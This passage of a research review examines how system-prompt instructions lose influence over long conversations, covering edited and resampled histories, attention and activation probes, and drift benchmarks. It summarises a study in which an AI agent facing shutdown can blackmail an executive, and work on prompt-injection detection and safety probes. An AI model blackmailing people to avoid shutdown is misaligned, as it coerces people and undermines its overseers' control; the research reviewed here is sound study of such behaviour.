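Three further runs would help, all with the same pressure toward profits in the final ten steps. In one, the model would have the emissions goal from the start, to show how well it follows that goal without a history of chasing profits. In another, it would keep the profit goal after step 15. In the last, it would have the profit goal with a history written under the emissions goal, so that each goal is tested with each kind of history. A graded score would also be better than a threshold, since the current rule would count a new instruction as a failure even if it led the model to move a third of the money.

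### Edited histories can look foreign

Two cells of the two-by-two design combine a system prompt with replies the model wrote under a different one. One objection is that this combination is unnatural, so the model's behavior may reflect the mismatch rather than the instruction.

There is good evidence that models respond to such mismatches. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of chat-trained models' next-token distributions as the models read various replies. Five models from different companies each had lower entropy on their own replies than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.14 to 0.58 bits in models with about 70 billion.

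In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote replies under eight personas and then read each reply under all eight. Next-token entropy was lowest when the persona in the system prompt matched the one that had written the text. This affects any test that uses JS divergence, because swapping the persona would flatten the next-token distribution even at tokens unrelated to the persona.

In behavioral tests for *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text in which it appeared to prefer the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, the model abandoned the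 inserted preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own.

Recognition depended largely on writing style, and resistance on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference. Having the same model write both histories removes the stylistic clue, but the conflict remains because the experiment studies it. If the assistant has the claims-desk rule and sees that it ignored the rule six times, it may correct itself. The reply alone won't show whether that correction is an effect of the rule itself or a reaction to an odd transcript.

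An experimenter can't rely on the model to point out that its earlier replies were replaced. When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue an altered conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 commented on the replaced replies without being prompted. Some of the clues models responded to were also unrelated to the text. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to the model's messages, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages.

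### Resampling instead of editing

The best reply to this objection is to use text the model would plausibly have written in that context. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such text with ordinary edits in *Thought Branches*. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, in a scenario where an AI agent reads company emails, learns that it is about to be shut down, and can blackmail the executive responsible. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns.

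The researchers wrote some of the sentences by hand and copied others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. They produced the rest by resampling: they let the model continue from the point of insertion many times and kept continuations that had the intended meaning. The handwritten and copied sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

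They also found that, in the blackmail scenario, the reasoning just after the insertion did not reflect the inserted sentence in 11% of cases when the sentence was resampled, 25% when it was handwritten, and 28% when it came from the same model's other runs. So inserted text has to fit what came before it, even if the same model wrote it. In the mixed cells of the two-by-two, an experimenter who uses edited histories and finds little relayed influence may therefore be underestimating it.

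In the airline example, the experimenter can use resampling to get a compliant history without the rule. They run the conversation with no rule and redraw each reply until it mentions the claims desk. If 5% of replies mention it, each compliant reply takes 20 draws on average, and six take about 120. Compliance may become more common as compliant replies build up, which would reduce the number of draws. The same method gives a noncompliant history with the rule in place, by redrawing each reply until it leaves out the desk.

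Resampling is also limited, because the selected replies match the original ones only in the feature the experimenter checked. If the rule also made the assistant more formal or less willing to discuss money, replies selected for the words "claims desk" would lack those changes, which may be part of how earlier replies influence later ones.

Macar and colleagues found some evidence that an instruction can leave traces of this kind. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 questions where the hint led the model to a wrong answer, and for each question they picked one piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, placed each shortened version after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish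 it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

This is close to a pure measurement of relayed influence, since the hint is gone and only the text written under it is left. However, the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably show a similar rise, because the later sentences lead up to the answer in both cases. A matched set of unhinted reasoning would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The researchers also found that the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. That finding doesn't depend on the selection, because it covers all the reasoning they collected.

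A model can also regenerate content that an experimenter deletes. Macar and colleagues found that a deleted idea often returned a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until it no longer came back. In the airline example, deleting the mention of the claims desk from one reply will have little effect if the rule is still in the system prompt and the next reply mentions the desk again.

### Following one changed reply for five turns

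*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* shows how long a single changed reply can keep affecting a conversation. The researchers simulated conversations between chatbots and users with mental health problems, and an automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. In each conversation, they took the first reply that scored 7 or higher, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a safer version, and continued the conversation from both versions. When they rewrote a user's message instead, they scored only the chatbot's next reply.

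Over the five turns after the rewritten reply, the chatbot scored an average of 0.41 points lower than in the original version. This difference shrank by an estimated 0.031 points per turn, or about 0.12 points between the first turn and the fifth. The shrinkage was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but a slow decline is hard to detect over five turns, so the data are compatible with either no fading or a moderate amount.

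The system prompts were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come through the conversation. Some of it may have come through the simulated user, which wrote new messages in response to each version. The rewritten reply also came from a different model than most of the conversation, and judging by the results of Macar and colleagues, a resampled reply might have had a larger effect.

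An experimenter could adapt this method to an instruction by starting with a conversation that has no rule in the system prompt. At turn 5, the experimenter draws one reply with the rule added and one without it, then removes the rule and continues the conversation separately from each reply. Over many pairs, any average difference at turn 10 is the rule's influence through a single reply.

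## Whether attention and internal activations can replace the perturbation test

Running the two-by-two design at every distance can take thousands of replies. It would take less computation to read numbers the model already produces, such as its attention to the system prompt or its activations, which are the values each layer passes to the next. Either can be a useful warning sign, but neither reliably shows how much an instruction still influences the replies.

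### The share of attention on the system prompt

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. When the model computes the next token, each head assigns a weight to every token in the context, and these weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies a vector computed from each token by that token's weight and adds up the results. The share of a head's attention that falls on the system prompt is

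π(t) = Σ α(t, i),

where α(t, i) is the weight of token i when the context is t tokens long, and the sum runs over the tokens of the system prompt.

If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in a context of 4,000. The share would shrink a little with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found a different pattern in LLaMA2-7B, an early Meta model. They tracked π(t) through 12 conversations between two copies of the model. The share stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one.

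Their plot shows only one of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They also measured drift in a different model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2. They wrote that they had shown "merely the co-occurrence" of falling attention and drift, and called the causal link a hypothesis.

Xiang found a pattern closer to simple dilution in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Attention to the prompt fell roughly in proportion to 1/t over 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% around that trend. But the text after the prompt came from Wikipedia, whereas the flat stretches in LLaMA2-7B occurred while the model wrote its own replies.

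### The cone argument

Li and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for the flat stretches and the drops. The model represents each token as a vector. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum and positive multiple of its members. Suppose the system prompt's vectors all lie in one narrow convex cone. A head's output is a sum with positive weights, so it stays in the cone as long as the head's matrices don't move vectors out of it. The next token's vector is then in the cone too, and so, by the same reasoning, are the vectors of all later tokens in the reply.

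The user's messages don't come from this process, so their vectors can point outside the cone. When they do, the smallest cone containing the whole conversation grows, and the system prompt's cone takes up a smaller fraction of it. Li and colleagues treat this fraction as a rough counterpart of π(t), which would explain why attention drops after a user message but not during a reply.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It leaves out normalization and the feedforward parts of each layer, which do much of a transformer's computation. It also assumes that the matrices keep vectors inside the cone and that each new token's vector is the model's final output rescaled to length 1.

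One result assumes that the vectors for the user's text point in random directions. The cone then almost certainly fills the whole space after slightly more than 4D user tokens, where D is the number of dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context window of 4,096. The tokens that fit in the window can span at most half of the dimensions, so the cone could never fill the space.

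Another result is more realistic because it only requires the user's tokens to add some new dimensions. However, it compares the sizes of the two cones without calculating any attention weights. The argument is therefore only a possible explanation for the pattern in LLaMA2-7B, and it doesn't show whether attention determines what the model writes.

### Attention share and influence

A small share of attention can decide a reply, because a head's output depends on the vectors it combines as well as their attention weights. Suppose a head puts 2% of its attention on the claims-desk rule and 98% on the rest of the conversation. At full weight, the rule's vector would raise the score of the word "claims" by 50 units, and the rest would lower it by 0.5. The net effect is 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 0.5 = +0.51, so the head raises the word's score.

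A large share of attention on the prompt can also be weak evidence of the prompt's influence, because trained models often attend heavily to the first token or to punctuation, whatever the prompt says. These tokens are called attention sinks, and π(t) may include them because a system prompt comes first. Xiang compared attention to the prompt with the measured effect of swapping it, at several stages in the training of Pythia-160m. Attention predicted how fast the effect fell, but only for a short period early in training. In the finished model, sinks dominated the attention weights but carried no information specific to the prompt.

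π(t) also misses influence that reaches the reply indirectly. At turn 40, a head can attend to a token from turn 10 whose internal state already reflects the rule. This is part of the rule's direct influence, because it doesn't require any change in the text of the conversation. In an untrained Pythia-160m, it accounted for 73% to 97% of the prompt's late effect beyond the first layer. In the trained model, the effects of attending to the prompt and attending to later tokens partly cancelled out. In the deeper layers, their combined effect faded faster than either one alone, so an experimenter who measured only one of them would have got the rate wrong.

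Scrambling a message can separate the attention it receives from its influence on the model. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks with a tool that always failed. After the model had failed several times, they inserted a user message and measured the attention it received while the model wrote its next tokens. They also recorded how often the model gave up on the task.

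| Inserted message | Share of attention | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice | 0.25 | 8% |
| Supportive message in the first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Supportive message in impersonal wording | 0.47 | 14% |
| First-person supportive message, scrambled | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention but had no visible effect, probably because its unusual word order drew attention without conveying anything. Ranking messages by attention can therefore give a different order from ranking them by effect. The measurement covers only one layer of one small model, and the message arrived in the middle of a task, so the figures may not apply to system prompts.

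Attention can also be nearly the same whether or not a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that forbid a particular word. It reports that, in the cases where the pressure to use the word was strongest, the words "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it didn't. The mention of the forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't.

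*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) goes further by blocking attention. The experimenters asked a model to write about one topic and inserted a different topic into its activations. Attention to the requested topic rose about threefold, but the model still followed the inserted one. Blocking this attention made no difference, although it did when nothing had been inserted. Without an insertion, the positions just before the reply accounted for only 6% to 8% of the attention to the requested topic, but in a 7-billion-parameter model they accounted for most of its effect.

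### Boosting the system prompt

Another way to test the role of attention is to increase the system prompt's share of it and see whether the model follows its instructions better. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, which raises the share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down all other attention so that the total is still 1. If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is 0.20. Relative weights within the system prompt and within the conversation stay the same.

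Split-softmax lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge, as did repeating the system prompt during the conversation and classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's outputs with and without the system prompt. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as the other two methods. It did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later.

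This doesn't prove that falling attention causes drift. Boosting the claims-desk rule would also help if its attention had never fallen but a growing number of contrary replies outweighed it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the benefit of such boosts without assuming that attention declines with distance. In its simplified model, an instruction fails when competing rules in the context dominate the result, and boosting the instruction counteracts them.

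Xiang's experiments provide better causal evidence, though only for small models. Xiang increased attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with distance, enough to cancel the dilution expected under even attention. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, the share of the prompt's effect left after a tenfold increase in distance rose from about 22% to 56%. An equally strong boost to a passage just after the prompt raised the share to only about 30%. So attention to the prompt helps preserve its effect, but the boost raised perplexity on ordinary text by 16%.

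A gentler boost improved instruction following in chat models. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to write in French, the boost raised the share of outputs that were fully in French over 2,048 generated tokens from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, however, the share of outputs that ended up talking about the instruction itself rose from 19% to at least 56%.

If dilution were the whole cause of drift, a boost that grows with distance should work better than a constant one of the same average strength. Xiang tested both in eight-turn conversations. Without a boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French. With the stronger version of the growing boost, 91% did, and with the matching constant boost, 88% did. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the two boosts differed by one conversation. We can't tell from this test whether the boost corrects a decline in attention or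 just makes the instruction stronger throughout.

### Contrastive decoding

A boost can also act on the output instead of on attention. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, ran the model twice for each token, once with the intended system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." They then calculated new scores for every possible next token:

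new score = score with the intended prompt + α × (score with the intended prompt − score with the default prompt).

Here α sets the strength of the boost and is unrelated to the attention weights above. The method amplifies whatever difference the intended prompt makes. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) had earlier used comparison runs that left out either just the rules or the whole system prompt.

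The scores are logits, whose differences give log-odds. Suppose the reply can name only the claims desk or the airport desk, and the rule raises the probability of the claims desk from 0.50 to 0.60. With α = 1, the probability rises to 0.69, and with α = 2 it rises to 0.77. If the rule makes no difference, the term in brackets is zero, so changing α has no effect.

The term in brackets is a swap test repeated at every token. When contrastive decoding makes a model follow its system prompt better, the prompt must still have had some direct influence to amplify. This is a stronger conclusion than split-softmax supports, but it doesn't explain why the influence was too weak before it was amplified.

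On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, setting α to 1 raised the strict score of Llama-3.1-8B by 8.5 points, from 71.8% to 80.3%. Four other models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points. With α = 2, those four scored lower than without the method. Dong and colleagues also told models to refuse questions outside an assigned field. At α = 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of such questions, up from 18%, but it accepted 73% of legitimate questions, down from 99%.

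Their setup has only one user message, so it doesn't test drift. Li and colleagues tested classifier-free guidance, a related method, in longer conversations and found it helped most in the first round and much less later. This would make sense if the system prompt's direct influence shrank, leaving less to amplify. An experimenter could check this by plotting the difference between the two runs at each distance, which would amount to a persistence curve.

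### Activations that change meaning

Activations hold more information than attention weights, and researchers often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property. An experimenter could train a probe on short conversations to predict when the assistant will refer a customer to the claims desk, then run it at turn 300. This assumes that activations mean the same thing at turn 300 as at turn 1.

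Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that this assumption can fail. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions paired with each possible answer, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated true answers from false ones. To make the direction more robust, they included examples from an "opposite day" conversation, where the user had asked for false answers. They then replayed longer conversations and measured the same direction again.

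The direction kept working for general science questions but often reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. After a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, false answers about chakras looked more "true" than true ones. A probe that passed a check on general facts would therefore have given the wrong result on chakras. The model's own accuracy also fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

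The change was much smaller after science-fiction stories that were clearly fictional. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth as the role changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations depend on the role the conversation gives the model. An early instruction often assigns a role, so a probe trained on short conversations may stop working when the persona drifts. The change was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so a test on a small model could miss it.

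They also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. One vector made the model more likely to answer yes before any conversation, but less likely to after the chakra conversation. In a conversation about consciousness, though, the vector had a similar effect at the beginning and the end. An experimenter therefore can't validate a steering vector in one long conversation and assume that it works in another.

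These results come from a handful of conversations, some of them written to be extreme. For the main results, the researchers measured activations after giving the model an answer, so they couldn't test whether the factuality direction had caused that answer.

A probe can fail on long contexts even if the activations keep their meaning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short inputs did worse on long ones. One reason is that many probes average their scores over all tokens. If 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a 200-token context but 0.005 in a 20,000-token context. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest score instead of the average. Training on long contexts also works,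 but it raised their training costs more than tenfold.

### Detecting task drift from activations

Comparing activations from two points in the same conversation removes the need for a fixed direction that represents the instruction. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to detect prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the model. The method records the activations at the last token after the model reads the user's request, and again after it reads the outside text. A simple classifier then uses the difference to predict whether the outside text contained an instruction.

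The classifier scored above 0.99 ROC AUC on six models. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text with a hidden instruction above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The test set included kinds of attack absent from the training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested longer passages to rule out that the classifier was only detecting extra length.

They call the model's departure from the user's task "task drift", but it differs from the gradual weakening of an early instruction. A prompt injection arrives at a known moment, so activations can be compared before and after it. The claims-desk rule could weaken over 300 turns without any single message causing a noticeable change. Comparing turn 300 with turn 1 wouldn't isolate that weakening, because most of the difference would come from the rest of the conversation. The classifier also detects that an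 instruction was present, whether or not the model went on to follow it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest the method could be adapted to conversations with many turns. It would then need a very low false-alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of turns would raise about ten false alarms in a thousand-turn conversation. Researchers have also tracked personas using a direction in the model's activations called the Assistant Axis.

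### When to use internal readings

Probes are most useful for monitoring when there are too many conversations to test one by one. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. An airline could run a probe on every conversation and run the perturbation test only on those with unusual scores.

The experimenter first has to calibrate the probe at every distance where it will be used. For example, they could run conversations with and without the claims-desk rule and check whether the probe's score predicts the rule's measured effect at turns 1, 10, 100 and 300. If it does at turn 10 but not at turn 300, the airline shouldn't use the probe at turn 300. The experimenter should repeat the check whenever the model changes.

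Even a well-calibrated probe for compliance has the same limitation as a compliance score, so the experimenter still has to change the rule to measure its influence. They can record how the change affects the model's internal activations, as Xiang did, to see which layers still respond to the rule.

Blocking attention from the current reply to the rule removes only the rule's direct effect on the reply. The reply can still attend to the activations from turns 1 to 39, which carry some of the rule's influence because the model computed them with the rule in context. Deleting the rule and rerunning the model on the whole conversation recomputes those activations without it.

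Reading attention may not save much work, either. Santana and Vico had to load a second copy of their model because the software they used for fast generation didn't provide attention weights. Removing the rule and rerunning the conversation also takes one extra pass through the text, and it measures the rule's effect on the output directly. Attention is more useful after a perturbation test has found an effect, for investigating how the model produced it.

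## How far instructions and goals drift over long conversations

Most researchers who study long conversations give the model an instruction once, leave it unchanged, and record how often the model still complies as the conversation continues. Their results seem to conflict. Some models lost their instructions within eight rounds, others settled at a steady level of drift, and a few hardly changed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the age of the models, the length of the conversations, and whether anyone in the conversation was pushing against the instruction.

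### Two chatbots in conversation

In an early test from 2024, Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested. For example, the agent's system prompt might tell it to reply in French, while the user's might tell it to be joyful. The copy playing the user opened with a random question, such as one about celebrity culture, and the two exchanged messages for eight rounds.

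To test the agent at round 5, the researchers replaced the partner's fifth message with a probe question and had the agent answer again. For the French instruction, the probe was "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a language detector scored the answer from 0 to 1. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program. The prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

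Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less as each conversation went on and began to follow its partner's. When the researchers asked the agent the partner's probe question, its score on the partner's instruction rose from round to round, although its context contained only the partner's replies and not the instruction itself. They also ran conversations in which the partner had an empty system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't explain the agent's drift from its own.

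The experiment had no agent without an instruction, so the scores include whatever LLaMA2 would have done anyway. This is a bigger problem for joyful replies than for French ones, and the average over 100 prompts mixes both kinds.

### Trading agents under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. They measured the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, both with and without pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. Comparing the two runs allows for ordinary investing mistakes, but the agent has the goal in both, so the comparison can't show what the agent would buy without one.

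When the system prompt only stated the goal, 30 steps of pressure produced drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. The researchers then added two sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other goal. Drift fell significantly in all four models and nearly disappeared. Because the pressure was the same with both prompts, the comparison measures the total effect of adding those sentences, including any effect through the history and portfolio each agent went on to build.

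In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits for a while and then return to minimizing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest version it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held.

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these strings the history contained, the more the agents drifted. The researchers called this only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, because most of the correlations with the original drift were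 not significant. An agent that copies random strings can't use the trading tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score. The experiment therefore shows that agents can start copying their earlier replies, but not how much copying contributed to the original drift.

The newer agents that Menon and colleagues tested mostly withstood the pressure but often adopted the drift in a weaker agent's history.

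### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. In one of their two tasks, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns as three bullet points of academic prose, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. In the other, taken from the τ-bench benchmark, the model under test played a customer with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight.

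At each turn t, they compared the model's next-token distribution, q, with that of GPT-4.1, p, given the same conversation and the original goal. The drift is the KL divergence

D(t) = D(q‖p).

They describe how it changes with the equation

D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is a systematic change that depends on the current drift, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate g, they fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

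D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

The expected change is zero when D(t) equals −a/b, which they call D*. Rearranging the equation shows what happens away from that level:

D(t + 1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D(t) − D*) + noise.

If b is between −1 and 0, each turn removes part of the gap between the current drift and D*. If b is between −2 and −1, the drift overshoots D* each turn but ends closer to it than before. If b is positive or below −2, the gap grows.

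For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. The line predicts that a drift of 25 will fall by 6.6 at the next turn and that a drift of 15 will rise by 7.7. When the researchers restated the original constraints during the conversation, the estimate of D* fell to 17.6.

### What the slope can show

When the change in drift from one turn to the next is regressed on the current drift, a negative slope is weak evidence that anything pulls drift back, because noise alone produces one. Suppose the drift at every turn is 15 plus a random error unrelated to the previous turn's. After an unusually high value, the next one will probably be lower because extreme values are rare. In a long series, the slope would be −1, and the line would explain half of the variation in the changes.

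This is almost exactly what Dongre and colleagues found for LLaMA-3.1-70B, where the slope was −1.05 and the regression explained 49% of the variation. If drift varies randomly around a fixed level, it still doesn't grow, so their main observation may be correct. But in that case the regression adds little to a plot of the average drift at each turn.

The short series is another problem, since eight turns give only seven changes. Even a quantity that moves at random, with no level it tends to return to, will usually show a negative slope over so few steps.

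The estimate of 17.6 with reminders is harder to defend because its slope, −2.44, is outside the range where the equation is stable. According to the equation, a gap of 1 would become −1.44 at the next turn and about 2.1 at the one after, so the drift would move away from 17.6. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The averages from τ-bench are better evidence of the reminders' effect. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence by 6% to 12% in the three models tested and raised an AI judge's ratings by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

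It is also unclear how much of the divergence is related to the instruction. LLaMA and GPT-4.1 phrase things differently whatever the user wants, and a KL divergence of 20 must come largely from tokens to which GPT-4.1 assigns almost no probability. If both models drifted in the same direction, the divergence between them could stay constant while both broke the constraints.

Removing the constraints from both models would show how large this problem is. If LLaMA-3.1-8B still diverged from GPT-4.1 by about 20, D* would mostly measure the difference between the two models. Comparing LLaMA with and without the constraints on the same conversation would be better still.

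### Fifty turns without pressure

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations and found that compliance kept falling. They simulated people who each asked 50 everyday questions, and added constraints from real chat logs, such as writing without pronouns. They kept only constraints that models broke at least 70% of the time when nobody had asked for them. Most compliance at the first turn must therefore come from the instruction, but this filter doesn't show how often a model with the same history would comply at turn 50 without the instruction.

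Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between turn 1 and turn 50 with one constraint given at the first turn. It fell by 38% with three constraints given at the start, and by 63% when the user introduced them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the tests with a single constraint. Some conversations may have outgrown a model's context window, in which case the software deleted the oldest turns. Any resulting loss of accuracy would be due to a missing instruction rather than drift.

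In another version, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41, so the length of the context alone can't explain the fall. The cause must have more to do with how far back the instruction is or with what the conversation contains after it. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start, perhaps because the history now held many replies written under other constraints.

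*DIAL* (2026) also provides evidence that drift has causes other than distance from the instruction. It describes a way to push a model toward a trait at every token it writes, without relying on the model attending to a distant instruction. The effect still weakened over ten turns. The original version's overall score fell to 0.75 by turn 10, while a version trained with earlier conversation turns in half of its examples stayed between 1.33 and 1.49. Something about multi-turn text makes the trait harder to maintain, and training can reduce the problem.

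In *When Instructions Change* (2026), training also helped on SysBench, which tests how well models follow system prompts over five turns. The score of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 52.3, but after training on synthetic conversations it fell only from 76.8 to 64.2. A trained model with 32 billion parameters lost 4.2 points.

Performance doesn't always fall as a conversation gets longer. *PASK* (2026) measures how well models detect what a user needs in conversations of up to 60 turns. Gemini-3-Flash improved from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12, while GPT-5-Mini fell from 86.7 to 70.3 over the conversation. Detecting needs is a different skill from following a rule, and it benefits from what the model learns about the user.

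### Agents and the kind of instruction

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The instruction was in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The experiment also included a baseline without the instruction, which most other experiments lack. In that baseline, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance must come from the instruction, either directly or through functions the agent had already marked.

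Across 1,650 sessions, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, 95% compliance would fall to about 91% after ten functions. The decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. It appeared in two of the three tasks that involved many functions, and McMillan found it only after looking at the data. An agent may also write different kinds of functions early and late in a task, which could affect compliance regardless of how far back the instruction is. Moving the instruction within the file, or lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference.

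Whether a model keeps following an early rule may depend more on the kind of rule than on how many turns have passed. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models work through a simulated software fault. The models read eight formatting rules at turn 2, and the user asked for a long report at a turn between 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. Of the four models with results for each rule, three showed this gap between prohibitions and requirements, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules at every distance.

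Earlier replies may explain the gap. A history full of incident numbers gives the model a pattern to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't show that bullet points are forbidden. Deleting the rules late in the conversation would test this.

Gamage's data also bear on whether to measure distance in tokens or turns. Failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns made no detectable difference (p = 0.78). However, many of the tokens came from tool descriptions Gamage had added. In the two models also tested with neutral padding, the content of those descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the descriptions' effect, so a count of tokens alone wouldn't have predicted the failures.

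*IHBench* (2026) tested voice agents that had to resume a task after an interruption. The log-odds of fulfilling the task fell by an average of 0.053 per turn in open-weight models and 0.016 in closed ones. At those rates, a 90% chance of fulfilling the task would fall to about 76% and 87%, respectively, after 20 turns. Two of OpenAI's voice models showed no decline. Later turns may involve harder parts of the task, so some of the decline may not be drift.

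### Separating pressure from length

When a user keeps pushing against an instruction, the pressure and the length of the conversation increase together, so either could cause a drop in compliance. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) separated the two. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight strict requirements, such as a budget limit. In one condition, the user said only "Continue" at each turn. In another, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. Both lasted six turns.

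Pressure lowered adherence by about a third of a point more than neutral turns did, on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's adherence was only 0.01 points lower under pressure than when it wrote a proposal in one turn. Llama-3.3-70B ended 93% of pressured runs with at least one requirement stretched or broken.

The models still had access to the requirements. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the brief, which the models did with about 97% accuracy. A model can therefore restate its instructions perfectly while breaking them. The brief was still in the context, so restating it did not test memory, but the result does make "the model forgot" a poor description of what happened.

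Measured drift depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 7.9% of GPT-5.4's pressured runs broke or stretched a requirement, but with GPT-5.4 itself as judge, 42.1% did. Human raters found more outright violations than the main AI judge, with at least one in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The two AI judges agreed much better on how far pressure lowered the average adherence score than on how many runs failed.

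Kruthof found that the equilibrium Dongre and colleagues proposed fitted these results only partly. Under pressure, adherence levelled off after turn 2, but the proposals kept getting more complicated. Whether drift has settled can thus depend on which aspect of the output the experimenter measures.

### Reminders

A new instruction works well even late in a conversation, so repeating the old one seems an obvious fix. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt helped most in the later rounds but used up context space. Gamage also restored compliance by restating the rules before the model reached the distance at which it usually began to fail.

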